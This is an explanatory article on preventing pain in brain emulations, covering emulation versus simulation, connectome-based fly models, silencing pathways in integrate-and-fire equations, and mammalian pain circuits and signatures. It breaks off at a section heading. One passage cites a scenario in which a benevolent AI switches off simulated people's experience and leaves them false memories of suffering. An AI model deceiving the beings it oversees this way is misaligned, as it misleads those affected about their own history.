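# Removing Pain from Brain Emulations: Silenced Pathways, Simulated Analgesics and Simulated Anesthetics

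## What is a brain emulation, and how might its pain be prevented?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail, not only its outward behavior. To make one, researchers would measure a particular brain, such as a mouse's or a person's, closely enough to rebuild it in software and run it. Some want emulations in order to learn how neural circuits produce perception and memory, and others want them in order to test treatments for brain disease quickly. Emulated animals might also replace living ones in the laboratory. But a model that copies everything in a mouse's brain also copies whatever makes the mouse feel pain, so the emulation might suffer too. If it could, using emulations would not satisfy people who object to animal experiments because they are cruel.

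Unlike veterinarians, modelers can edit any signal in the model. Anders Sandberg, a philosopher and computational neuroscientist who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has proposed using this ability to prevent pain in emulations.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. It defines a simulation as a system that gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by whatever means, and an emulation as one that does so through the same internal processes. In the report's example, a language model trained on somebody's diary may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain the memory trace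 itself, or would report that there was none.

The distinction matters for pain because a simulation can reproduce a wince without containing anything like the mechanisms of pain. If an emulated mouse flinches, it does so for the same reasons as the original mouse. An emulation can still be inaccurate, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat fidelity, meaning how closely the model's activity and behavior match the original's, as a separate measurement. They place models on seven scales of detail, including the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included and the range of chemical signals.

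### Building an emulation

To build an emulation, researchers first record the activity of a living animal's neurons, the cells that carry signals through the nervous system. They do this with electrodes or with microscopes that detect fluorescent markers of activity. They can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light, a technique called optogenetics, and watch how the rest of the network responds. Modelers tune the emulation to some of the recordings and later check its predictions against recordings they held back.

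The next step, mapping, destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometers thick, and image the slices, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds its synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. People then correct the software's mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. A connectome made with an electron microscope shows very little about which chemical messenger a synapse uses or which receptors are on the receiving side. This is a serious gap for simulating painkillers, which act on particular molecules.

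In the third step, modelers write equations for the neurons and synapses and run them. The simplest common model of a neuron adds up its inputs and fires a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. More detailed models follow the opening and closing of ion channels in the cell's membrane. Simulated synapses can have fixed strengths or strengthen and weaken with use.

An emulated brain also needs an emulated body in a simulated environment to function properly, as Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* points out in its account of a talk by Sandberg. This makes pain much easier to prevent, because the signals the brain receives from an emulated hand, for example, are numbers that the modelers supply.

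### Where the field stands in late 2026

No existing animal emulation would settle arguments about fidelity, let alone about pain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The table combines their account of recording and mapping with neuron counts from the web edition of their *Research Report* (2025).

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Widest recording of single neurons |
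|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | about 300 | complete, in about ten versions | about half the nervous system |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing under way | about 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete for adults | tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimeter of visual cortex | about a million neurons |
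| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimeter of temporal cortex | tiny areas, in clinical patients |

Scientists have long had the worm's complete wiring diagram, and models of the worm in a simulated body now reproduce some of its basic behaviors. Yet scientists have not succeeded in emulating its brain activity, says Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the problem, in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* He concludes that a wiring diagram alone holds too little information. Flies have drawn more attention lately. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announces a map of a male fly's complete brain, and in *Trym Braathen's quick takes*, Braathen asks whether a company's virtual fly could feel pain.

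Most current models also leave out neuromodulation, the slower chemical signaling that adjusts how whole groups of neurons respond. The body's own painkilling chemicals work partly this way, so a simulated opioid would have nothing to act on in such a model.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade and cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars per project. The McGovern Institute reports an estimate that just mapping the wiring of a mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years. AI may shorten these times, since it already does much of the neuron tracing.

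Some "digital brains" in the news don't belong on this path. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project, announced in November 2026, to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. This imaging cannot distinguish individual neurons. Even if the model predicted brain activity very well, it would be a simulation in the sense above, with no pain pathway copied from a brain to silence.

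### What happens when a hand touches a hot pan

Suppose a cook grabs a pan by its hot handle. The heat excites nociceptors, sensory neurons in the skin that respond to damaging or potentially damaging stimuli. They pass signals across synapses to neurons in the spinal cord, and other neurons carry the signals up to the brain. This process of detecting the stimulus and transmitting signals about it is called nociception. The cook's hand jerks back, often before the cook feels anything.

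Pain is the unpleasant experience that usually follows nociception. Freethink's *“Off-switch” in mouse brains offers new hope for pain relief* explains that nociceptive signals go to several parts of the brain, and we feel pain only after the brain has processed them. Either can occur without the other. An anesthetized patient's nociceptors keep firing during surgery while the patient feels nothing, and an amputee can feel pain in a missing hand. Even when both occur, nociception is a poor measure of pain. The World Economic Forum's *Your brain can be fooled into feeling pain relief. Here's how* (2017) notes that people in the same situation can feel quite different amounts of pain.

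Suffering includes any markedly unpleasant experience, not just pain. The cook may be frightened by the look of the burn, and may lie awake worrying about the wages lost while the hand is bandaged. A painkiller could remove all of the cook's pain without relieving the fear or the worry.

Analgesia is the reduction or absence of pain in someone who may remain awake, as when a tablet stops the cook's burn from throbbing. If the burn needs surgery, an anesthesiologist may use general anesthesia, a reversible drug-induced state meant to combine unconsciousness, amnesia, immobility and a blunted response to injury. An MIT summary of a review of anesthetic practice lists opioids, lidocaine and ibuprofen-like drugs among those that act against nociception, and distinguishes them from propofol, which mainly lowers arousal. Ketamine does both, acting on nerve cells leading to the spinal cord and on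 the cortex, where it reduces arousal.

### Would an emulation feel anything?

Researchers dispute whether a brain emulation could be conscious, and current research will not settle the question soon. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 experts, whose median estimate was 88% that brain simulations, including whole-brain emulations, could in principle have subjective experiences. Their median estimate for machine-learning systems was 70%. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who already find digital minds plausible or important. The usual reason to expect a faithful emulation to be conscious is functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system's parts do and not on what they are made of. In a 2020 survey that the paper cites, functionalism was the most popular view of consciousness among philosophers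 of mind, but only 36% accepted or leaned toward it.

*Sims and Vulnerability* cites Eric Mandelbaum, who argued in 2022 that functionalism has serious problems. In December 2026, two neuroscientists and a philosopher were still debating whether brains compute cognition, in The Transmitter's *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026). If they don't, running a brain's equations on a computer might leave out what matters. Measuring consciousness may not settle the question either. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a theorist whom the McGovern Institute interviewed, doubts that any current theory of consciousness gives reason to trust a measurement of it, or that predictions valid for human brains would hold for machines.

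### Sandberg's precautionary principle

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a "principle of analogy" for judging how to treat virtual animals, without trying to resolve the dispute. According to BioEdge, Sandberg thinks it best to assume that an emulation may have the same mental properties as the original, and to treat the two alike. On that assumption, pinching an emulated mouse's tail is as cruel as pinching a living mouse's tail.

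The case for the principle starts from Sandberg's description of an emulation, quoted in the publisher's press release *Can software suffer?* (Cision, 2014), as a model whose internal causal structure is essentially the same as the original brain's. If that structure is what produces suffering in a mouse, an emulation of the mouse can suffer too. Nobody knows whether the structure is what produces suffering. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer and have no easy way to prove it, and concluded that we should be "better safe than sorry". Sparing a program that cannot feel would cause some inconvenience, whereas hurting one that can feel could mean torturing as many copies as the laboratory runs.

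This argument is about how to act under uncertainty, and it gives no reason to think that emulations feel. A reader convinced by Mandelbaum could reply that the chance is too small to justify much trouble, and the principle doesn't specify how large the chance must be. Evidence can override the principle, though. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* quotes Sandberg as saying that emulations "should be treated as the corresponding animal system absent countervailing evidence". Asked what such evidence would be, Sandberg said the simple case is internal electrical activity that looks nothing like the real animal's, which would suggest that the model is not a close copy. Activity resembling an epileptic seizure might also point to an absence of consciousness, but Sandberg found that case more worrying because the model would be getting closer to the real animal.

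If applied consistently, the principle also covers altered emulations. An emulated mouse on a simulated opioid should be compared with a living mouse on an opioid, and if the living mouse still suffers, the precaution still applies. Evidence from biological brains is therefore relevant to the whole subject, though nobody can be sure that it transfers to software.

### Four ways of preventing the pain

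Sandberg had proposed virtual painkillers for virtual mice in the talk that Gizmodo covered. He gave Live Science two options, virtual painkillers or leaving pain systems out of the model. He told Ars Technica that virtual painkillers would be far better than real ones, explaining, "You literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain." These remarks conflate several edits to the model that can fail for different reasons. Including anesthesia, there are four such edits.

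Modelers could withhold the signals that normally trigger pain. When the emulated cook grabs the hot pan, the software simulating the body does not send the burst of nociceptor activity. This takes almost no effort in an emulation of the brain alone, because nociceptors lie outside the brain and modelers have to supply their signals anyway. But the brain model is unchanged, so it keeps its capacity for pain, which can arise without any signal from the body.

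In silencing, the signals reach the brain, but the modelers stop chosen neurons or synapses there from influencing the rest of the network. The attraction of emulation is that one can copy a brain without understanding it. People who can create a digital brain capable of suffering therefore may not know enough to bypass its pain centers, although Ars Technica optimistically argues that they should. A modeler cannot switch off a circuit that nobody has identified, and Jeffrey Brown, who builds AI tools for mapping brains, told the McGovern Institute that we lack even a list of all the circuits in the human brain.

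A simulated analgesic would avoid some of that difficulty by imitating a drug known to work. The modelers would change the behavior of every neuron and synapse that the drug affects, in the way the drug changes it, and leave the emulation awake. They could do this without knowing which circuits produce pain, but they would need to know which cells carry the drug's molecular targets, and most connectomes lack that information. A faithful copy would also reproduce the drug's side effects and its failures to relieve pain.

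The most drastic choice is a simulated anesthetic, which aims to remove all experience while it lasts. It would also remove most of the behavior that makes an emulated animal worth studying. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) describes a scenario in which the behavior would continue. A benevolent AI simulating past people could turn off their experience whenever pain passed a certain threshold, then leave them with false memories of having suffered. During that time they would be what philosophers call zombies, beings that act as if conscious but feel nothing. No anesthetic does this to an animal, because anesthetics also suppress the behavior.

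A threshold of that sort requires monitoring for pain, and any of the four methods could be set to start when pain is detected. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) considers an imaginary company that owns an emulation named Emma. The company might monitor Emma's states and keep her out of those known to accompany pain in humans, or alter her architecture so that she is less open to certain kinds of suffering. The paper gives two reasons to doubt that this would work. Training would push Emma into states far outside the normal human range, where neuroscience may be unable to identify which states are painful. The company's incentive is also to prevent the appearance of suffering, which it could do by silencing only the circuits for crying out.

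## How would a pathway be silenced in a simulated nervous system?

A modeler silences a pathway in a simulated nervous system by changing a few numbers in the equations for its neurons and synapses. Making the change takes seconds, but choosing the right numbers is much harder. A poor choice can stop an animal's visible reaction to injury while much of the signal still reaches its brain.

### The equations for one neuron

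One version of the simple threshold model of a neuron is called leaky integrate-and-fire. It tracks the voltage across the cell's membrane. Signals from other neurons push the voltage up or down, and between signals it leaks back toward a resting value. Each pulse that the neuron fires is called a spike. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used these equations, slightly rearranged here, for every neuron in a fly's brain:

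dvᵢ/dt = (E − vᵢ + gᵢ) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

In the first equation, vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, and dvᵢ/dt is its rate of change. E is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts (mV), and gᵢ is the combined input from all the neurons that connect to neuron i. T, which is 20 milliseconds, determines how slowly the voltage responds. The second equation describes how the input fades, and τ, which is 5 milliseconds, determines how fast. When vᵢ reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, and its voltage returns to E and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds, whatever input it receives.

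When neuron j fires, gᵢ jumps by a weight wⱼᵢ after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds. The weight is the number of synapses from j to i multiplied by 0.275 mV. It is negative if neuron j is inhibitory, meaning that j makes its targets less likely to fire.

Suppose neuron j has 100 synapses onto neuron i. One spike adds 27.5 mV to gᵢ, but gᵢ fades so quickly that the voltage rises by at most about 4.3 mV. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so neuron i doesn't fire. If a second neuron with 100 synapses onto neuron i fires at the same moment, the voltage can rise by 8.7 mV, enough to make neuron i fire.

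### Four edits

| Edit | Change to the model | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an input | Stop chosen sensory neurons from firing | Everything downstream, which other inputs can still activate |
| Hold a neuron at rest | Keep vᵢ equal to E | Routes that go around the neuron |
| Set a synapse to zero | Set wⱼᵢ = 0 | Neuron j's effects on its other targets |
| Scale a synapse down | Multiply wⱼᵢ by a number between 0 and 1 | A weaker version of the same signal |

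The threshold makes the effect of scaling weights hard to predict. If a modeler halves both weights in the example above, the peak rise drops from 8.7 mV to 4.3 mV and neuron i stops firing. If its input had been far above the threshold, the same edit would only have slowed its firing.

Setting all of a neuron's outgoing weights to zero has the same effect on the rest of the network as holding the neuron at rest. But a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero keeps firing, so a program that monitored it for signs of pain would still raise an alarm.

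In living flies, biologists can inhibit a neuron's firing with an added potassium channel or block transmission across its synapses with a heat-sensitive protein. *Nociception in fruit fly larvae* (Boivin, Zhu and Ohyama, 2023) lists both tools, among others. Experimenters can therefore check a model's predictions by silencing the same type of neuron in an animal.

Silencing an inhibitory neuron can strengthen a signal. In the fly model, one group of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connects directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, but barely activates it. When Shiu and colleagues silenced three inhibitory neurons in the model, the touch signal got through. They had not tested this in live flies, but it follows from the model's equations. A modeler who silenced the wrong cells in a nociceptive pathway could strengthen the nociceptive signal in the same way.

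### Silencing neurons in a whole-brain model

The model by Shiu and colleagues is the main precedent for this kind of editing. It contains 127,400 neurons from a wiring map of an adult female fly's brain. The team took most values from earlier work and tuned only one, the 0.275 mV effect of a single synapse. They activated sensory neurons by making them fire at random times with a chosen average rate. They ran each experiment 30 times, for one simulated second each, and counted every neuron's spikes.

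Most of the tests concerned feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment. The team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, then silenced each of the 200 most active neurons in turn by eliminating its output. They counted a neuron as required if silencing it cut MN9's firing by at least 20%. Of the 47 neurons that responded to sugar and could drive MN9 when activated alone, only 14 were required.

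Silencing a single neuron generally had the largest effect when the sugar signal was weak. With stronger input, other neurons could make up for the missing one. If nociceptive circuits are similarly redundant, an edit that blocks the response to a pinprick might not block the response to a burn.

Most of the model's silencing predictions held up in live flies. The researchers used a light-activated channel to silence six types of neuron that the model predicted were required for extending the proboscis to water, and silencing five of the six reduced the response. Silencing four of the five types predicted to be unnecessary made no difference. Across all 164 predictions that the team could test, including many about activating neurons, 91% were correct. That figure is somewhat inflated by a screen of 106 cell types, most of which did nothing when activated. Without the screen, accuracy was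 84%. The wiring matters, because after the team shuffled the connection weights at random, sugar activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations.

Some of the model's failures matter more for pain than its overall score does. Live flies need a cell type called Usnea to feed, but the model predicted that they would not. Usnea cells process neuropeptides, small signaling proteins that can act far from a synapse. When the team blocked this processing, feeding was impaired much as it was when they silenced the cells. The model leaves out neuropeptides, as well as receptors, the shapes of neurons and direct electrical connections between them. Its neurons are also silent until something drives them, so it does a poor job of simulating any circuit that steady inhibition normally suppresses.

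The model also depends on guesses about chemistry. It treats the transmitter glutamate as inhibitory, though in flies glutamate can be either inhibitory or excitatory. When the researchers made it excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. A similar error in a nociceptive circuit could reverse the predicted effect of silencing a neuron. The model has been tested on taste and grooming, so its accuracy for injury is still unknown.

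### How a fly larva responds to injury

Ohyama, Schneider-Mizell and colleagues (2015), in *A multilevel multimodal circuit enhances action selection in Drosophila*, traced a nociceptive circuit from the body wall to movement in the larva of the same species. When a parasitic wasp stings a larva, the larva rolls sideways like a corkscrew and then crawls away quickly. Its main nociceptors, the class IV neurons, branch across the body wall and respond to harmful heat, strong pressure and some chemicals. Other sensory neurons detect vibration, such as the beating of the wasp's wings.

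Both kinds of signal converge on the Basin neurons in the nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. The Basins connect to two other types of neuron, A05q and A23g, which connect to Goro, a pair of neurons that triggers the roll. A second route runs from the Basins up to the brain through ascending neurons, then down to Goro through descending neurons.

The researchers activated parts of this circuit by putting a heat-sensitive channel in chosen neurons and warming the larvae. Strong activation of one Basin type, Basin-4, made 45% of the larvae roll, and also activating Basin-1, which responds mainly to vibration, raised this to 70%. Activating only the Goro pair made 76% roll. Silencing Basin-4 reduced rolling in larvae that received both nociceptive and vibration signals. Silencing a group of neurons that included Goro also reduced this rolling, though the genetic line used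 for this also marked a few neurons in the brain. An emulation would allow a more precise test, because a modeler could silence only the two Goro neurons.

The effect depends on which neurons are silenced. Silencing the class IV neurons removes most nociceptive input at its source but spares the class III neurons, which detect harmful cold. Silencing the Basins blocks much of the signal to both the nerve cord and the brain. But Boivin and colleagues describe several other types of neuron that also receive class IV signals, and two of these types connect toward the muscles by routes that bypass Goro. Silencing Goro alone would remove the main command to roll but leave the Basins' signals to the brain intact. A modeler who judged success by whether the larva stopped rolling might well choose Goro, although nobody knows whether a larva feels anything when those signals arrive.

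The circuit's sensitivity also depends on neuromodulators, whose effects a model built from synapses alone would miss. Some neurons that receive class IV signals release a neuropeptide that the larva needs to respond normally to harmful pressure. In larvae that grow up among noxious chemicals, serotonin weakens the signal from the class IV neurons to their targets.

### From the body to the brain

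The whole-brain model is of an adult fly, and adults have different circuits from larvae. *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila* (Jones, Sustar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the class IV neurons that survive into adulthood, about 30 in the abdomen, respond to a probe at 40°C. Their fibers enter the nerve cord, where 49% of their synapses are onto ascending neurons. For neurons that sense touch or leg position, the share is below 30%.

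A map of the brain alone therefore lacks the abdominal nociceptors' endings and their first synapses. It includes the upper ends of the ascending neurons, which a modeler can make fire, but the modeler first has to know which of them carry nociceptive signals. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) reports about 1,800 ascending neurons. Earlier maps of the brain and cord came from different flies, and researchers had matched only a minority of the neurons running between them.

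The missing cord also makes behavior harder to interpret. Eon Systems, a startup, connected Shiu's brain model to a virtual fly body and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that the brain model only selects actions such as walking or grooming, and that ready-made software carries them out in place of roughly 15,000 neurons in the cord. If such a fly flinched, the movement could come entirely from that software.

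The male fly map published in September 2026 closes much of this gap. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that the map has 166,700 neurons and describes it as the first to join a fly's brain and cord through an intact neck, although Bates and colleagues had published a joined map of a female in June. With either map, a modeler can follow a signal within one animal from a nociceptor's ending in the cord to the brain and back to the motor neurons. The male map is more complete. About 40% of its synaptic connections have identified neurons at both ends, compared with 18% in the female map, according to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the published paper. The unassigned connections could include parallel routes that a model built from the map would lack.

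Berg and colleagues also looked for the main routes from sensory neurons to motor neurons. They treated each connection as a pipe with limited capacity and calculated the greatest flow the network could carry. This method could help a modeler find candidates for silencing, but it can't rule routes out, because it ignores whether connections excite or inhibit and the flow can reach its maximum without using every path. Many neurons in the neck also combine signals from several senses or influence several parts of the body, so silencing them would probably disrupt more than nociception.

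Some of the parallel routes produce different behaviors. Jones and colleagues used light to activate three groups of ascending neurons in adult flies. Activating one group made the flies jump and walk faster, but did not make them avoid the lit area. Activating another made them walk faster and avoid the lit area. This second group connects to brain circuits that use dopamine to form memories of unpleasant events. The team did not silence any of these neurons, so it is unclear whether either behavior depends on a single group.

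### When withdrawal stops but the signal continues

Imagine an emulated animal in which injury activates two routes. A relay carries all of the signal that makes the animal withdraw. It also carries 60% of the signal to a second area, whose activity tracks valence, meaning how good or bad an event is for the animal. The other 40% gets there by a parallel route. If r and p are the fractions of the relay and the parallel route that still work, then:

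withdrawal = r

valence signal = 0.6r + 0.4p

| Edit | Withdrawal | Valence signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Halve the relay's output | 50% | 70% |
| Silence the relay | 0% | 40% |
| Silence the parallel route | 100% | 60% |
| Silence the parallel route and zero the relay's synapses onto the valence area | 100% | 0% |

If the modeler silences the relay, the animal no longer pulls away, but 40% of the valence signal remains. An observer who saw only the behavior might wrongly conclude that the problem is solved. In the last row, the animal withdraws as before although no signal reaches the valence area, so the same observer might make the opposite mistake. Real flies can also react without a signal reaching the brain. When Jones and colleagues activated the nociceptors of headless flies, the flies kicked and groomed their abdomens.

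The percentages measure signal strength, and 40% of the signal might not feel 40% as bad. Because neurons have firing thresholds, a test can also miss the signal that remains. Suppose the relay raises the voltage of neurons in the valence area by 6 mV, the parallel route adds 4 mV, and the neurons fire at 7 mV above rest. Once the relay is silent, the remaining 4 mV is too little to make them fire, and a test with this injury would find the valence area quiet. But an injury that doubled the input would produce 8 mV through the parallel route alone, and the neurons would fire again. Modelers would need to test a range of injuries and record from the valence area directly, which is easy in software if they know where the area is.

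In Jones and colleagues' experiments, flies avoided places where light had activated their nociceptors, and kept doing so for at least 30 seconds after the light went off. A test for such avoidance might detect a signal that a test for jumping would miss.

### What each level of detail allows

Researchers can delete neurons or synapses from a bare wiring map and see which routes remain, but the map has no voltages, so they can't tell how strongly the remaining neurons would fire.

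An integrate-and-fire model allows all four edits, for any length of time. But the fly model cannot be given morphine, because morphine acts on particular receptors and the model has none. It represents each connection only as a number of synapses and a plus or minus sign. A modeler could imitate the drug by scaling down the synapses that morphine is known to weaken in living animals, but would have to specify which ones and by how much. The imitation would have only the side effects that the modeler thought to include. Edits to slower chemical signals have the same problem. Shiu's model treats neurons that release dopamine or serotonin as ordinary excitatory neurons, so silencing them removes only some fast excitation.

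Models that include ion channels, such as Hodgkin-Huxley models, allow finer edits. A modeler can weaken the sodium channels in chosen neurons, much as the local anesthetic lidocaine does. Simulating an opioid also requires receptor information, which most connectomes lack, and a rule for how each receptor responds when the drug binds to it.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe expansion microscopy as a possible way to fill that gap. It swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its synapses, and it keeps molecular labels in place. The labels could show where receptors are, but modelers would still have to work out how strongly each receptor affects its cell. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that passively recording a brain's activity often isn't enough to determine such values, because different values can fit the same recordings. Two models could therefore match the same untreated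 animal but respond differently to the same simulated dose.

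## Is there a single pain circuit to switch off?

As far as anyone knows, mammals have no single pain circuit that a modeler could switch off. Nociceptive signals leave the spinal cord by several routes and reach many parts of the brain. One man who had lost nearly all of three brain regions that researchers often link to pain still found ice water extremely unpleasant. The signals are easiest to stop in the spinal cord or brainstem, before they spread out, and hardest to stop in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

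### From skin to cortex

When a cook grabs a hot pan, nociceptors in the hand send spikes to the spinal cord along two main kinds of fiber. Aδ fibers have a thin insulating sheath and carry signals at 20 to 30 meters per second, according to *The Role of the Thalamus in Nociception*. C fibers have no sheath and carry them at 0.5 to 2 meters per second. Over a meter of nerve, the fast signals take at most a twentieth of a second and the slow ones take half a second to two seconds, so a burn often hurts first sharply, then dully. Withholding only the fast signals from an emulation would leave the dull pain in place.

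Both kinds of fiber end in the dorsal horn, a region at the back of the spinal cord. Neurons there excite projection neurons, whose long fibers climb to the brain through the front and side of the cord in a bundle called the anterolateral tract. Many of these fibers first cross to the other side of the cord, so signals from the left hand reach mainly the right half of the brain. Doctors learned the tract's importance from patients with damage there, who lost the sense of pain and temperature on the opposite side of the body (Chen, Bleimeister and colleagues, 2024, *The functional and anatomical characterization of three spinal output pathways*).

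Textbooks divide the tract into two routes. The spinothalamic route runs to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and the spinoparabrachial route runs to the parabrachial nucleus, a cluster of neurons in the brainstem. The Salk Institute's *From injury to agony* (2025) describes the traditional view, in which the spinothalamic route carries the sensory component of pain (its location, strength and type) and the spinoparabrachial route carries the affective component, which makes pain unpleasant. The table gives the usual account of each region's role. It draws mostly on *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy*, but the amygdala entry comes from *Amygdala Plasticity and Pain* and the parabrachial nucleus entry from *Pain Perception and Modulation*.

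| Region | Usual account of its contribution |
|---|---|
| Parabrachial nucleus | General alarm for many kinds of threat |
| Lateral thalamus | Relays the location, strength and kind of pain |
| Medial thalamus | Relays signals for unpleasantness and arousal |
| Primary and secondary somatosensory cortex | Location, strength and kind of pain |
| Posterior insula, the back of a fold hidden in the side of the brain | Mostly the sensory component |
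| Anterior insula, the front of the same fold | Unpleasantness |
| Cingulate cortex (front and middle), on the inner face of each half of the brain | Unpleasantness and the drive to act |
| Amygdala, deep in the temporal lobe | Emotional significance and learned fear |

The neuroscientist A. D. Craig proposed a rival scheme, also summarized by Chen and colleagues, that groups pain with the senses that monitor the body's internal state, such as hunger, rather than with touch. On this view, the signals that matter for pain come from neurons in the outermost layer of the dorsal horn and pass through the thalamus to the insula, where pain becomes conscious. If Craig were right, this pathway would be an obvious one for a modeler to cut.

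Chen and colleagues used viruses to label spinal neurons in mice according to where their fibers ended. Neurons that projected to the parabrachial nucleus outnumbered those that projected to the front of the main touch area in the thalamus by three to one, and hardly any projected to both. The team gave each group an engineered receptor so that a drug could switch the neurons on or off. Activating the parabrachial group made mice flinch, guard and lick a hind paw, although nothing had hurt the paw, while activating the thalamic group had no visible effect.

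Switching the neurons off gave a matching result. When the researchers inhibited the parabrachial group, mice reacted less to an irritant injected into the paw. Inhibiting the thalamic group left that reaction unchanged but made the mice slip more often on a narrow beam. The thalamic pathway, which textbooks describe as responsible for the sensory side of pain, therefore seems to help guide movement in mice. A modeler who relied on the textbook account and silenced this pathway might impair an emulated mouse's movement without relieving its pain. However, these experiments tested behavior, and a mouse could lose part of a sensation without licking its paw any less.

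The parabrachial group also carries information about location. Activating these neurons at neck level made mice lick a forelimb, and activating those in the lower back made the mice lick a hind limb, always on the same side as the activated neurons. Many of the neurons also branch to the medial thalamus and other areas, so setting only their parabrachial synapses to zero would not stop the whole signal.

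### The pain matrix and its critics

Ronald Melzack and Kenneth Casey proposed in 1968 that pain has interacting sensory, affective and cognitive dimensions. The cook feels a burn across the palm, wants it to stop, and judges whether it is serious. *Pain Modulation in Waking and Hypnosis in Women* explains that this proposal implied a widely distributed network of neurons and no "brain pain centre". Rare patients with pain asymbolia help to answer a separate question, whether the unpleasantness can go while the sensation stays.

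Brain scans later seemed to reveal the network. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which roughly follow the activity of nearby neurons. In hundreds of studies, brief painful stimuli activated much the same regions: the thalamus, the somatosensory cortices, the insula and the cingulate cortex. Researchers called these regions the "pain matrix". Many concluded that some or all of its activity was specific to pain, because it appeared reliably during pain and often increased as people reported more pain.

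That conclusion depends on reverse inference, which means reasoning from a region's activity back to a mental state. Suppose one event in ten is painful, and a region responds to 95% of painful events and 60% of other striking events. Out of 1,000 events, the region responds to 95 painful ones and 540 painless ones, so only about 15% of its responses are to pain. Some researchers made this mistake when they inferred from matrix activity that patients in a minimally conscious state can feel pain, as *Spatial Patterns of Brain Activity Preferentially Reflecting Transient Pain and Stimulus Intensity* points out. A program that monitored the same regions in an emulation could raise false alarms for the same reason.

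Giandomenico Iannetti and André Mouraux have argued that much of the pain matrix responds to salience, meaning how strongly an event demands attention. Painful events are nearly always salient, so researchers cannot separate the two by scanning someone in pain. *Common brain activations for painful and non-painful aversive stimuli* describes a 2011 experiment in which Mouraux and colleagues compared painful stimuli with painless ones from several senses. Both kinds activated similar areas, and the size of the response largely followed how salient people found the stimulus, whichever sense it came through.

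fMRI combines the activity of many neurons, so the overlap might have come from different cells lying close together. Liberati, Klöcker and colleagues (2016), in *Nociceptive Local Field Potentials Recorded from the Human Insula Are Not Specific*, used electrodes inside the insula, which locate activity much more precisely. At 47 sites, they recorded responses to nociceptive stimuli, vibration, sounds and sights. All four produced consistent responses in both the front and the back of the insula. Even these electrodes record groups of neurons, so the insula could still contain a few cells specific to pain.

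### A signature for pain

Tor Wager and colleagues took a different approach in 2013. They stopped asking whether a region was active and looked for a pattern across many regions. Their "neurologic pain signature" covers only regions that earlier studies had linked to pain, as *The neurologic pain signature responds to nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory treatment vs placebo* explains. It gives each small cube of tissue in those regions a fixed weight, positive or negative, and adds up the results:

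score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Here x₁ is the activity in one cube and w₁ is its weight. With two cubes weighted 2 and −1, a burn that produces activity of 3 in the first and 1 in the second would score 5. A loud noise that produces 1 and 3 would score −1. The average activity is 2 both times, so an ordinary comparison of regions would show no difference.

*Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* reports that, in 90% to 100% of individuals across four studies, the signature distinguished bodily pain from harmless warmth, anticipating pain, remembering pain and seeing pictures of people who had rejected them. The signature's score followed reported pain more closely than it followed the heat, and it fell substantially when people received remifentanil, an opioid.

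Wager's result and Iannetti's objection can both be right, because regions that respond to anything salient might respond in a different pattern when the salient thing hurts. But the signature is a limited guide for editing an emulation. In the studies behind it, ratings of intensity and unpleasantness rose and fell together so closely that the researchers could not separate them. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* found that this and other earlier signatures also could not predict how much pain people's faces showed.

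A bigger problem is that the weights describe a correlation. They help predict pain but don't identify the neurons that cause it, and each cube contains a huge number of neurons. A modeler could bring the score to zero by silencing every cube with a large positive weight and still not know whether the pain had gone. The signature would work better as one of several indicators of possible pain, but modelers would still have to recalibrate it, because an emulation has no blood flow to scan unless they simulate that too.

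### Matrix activity in people who cannot feel pain

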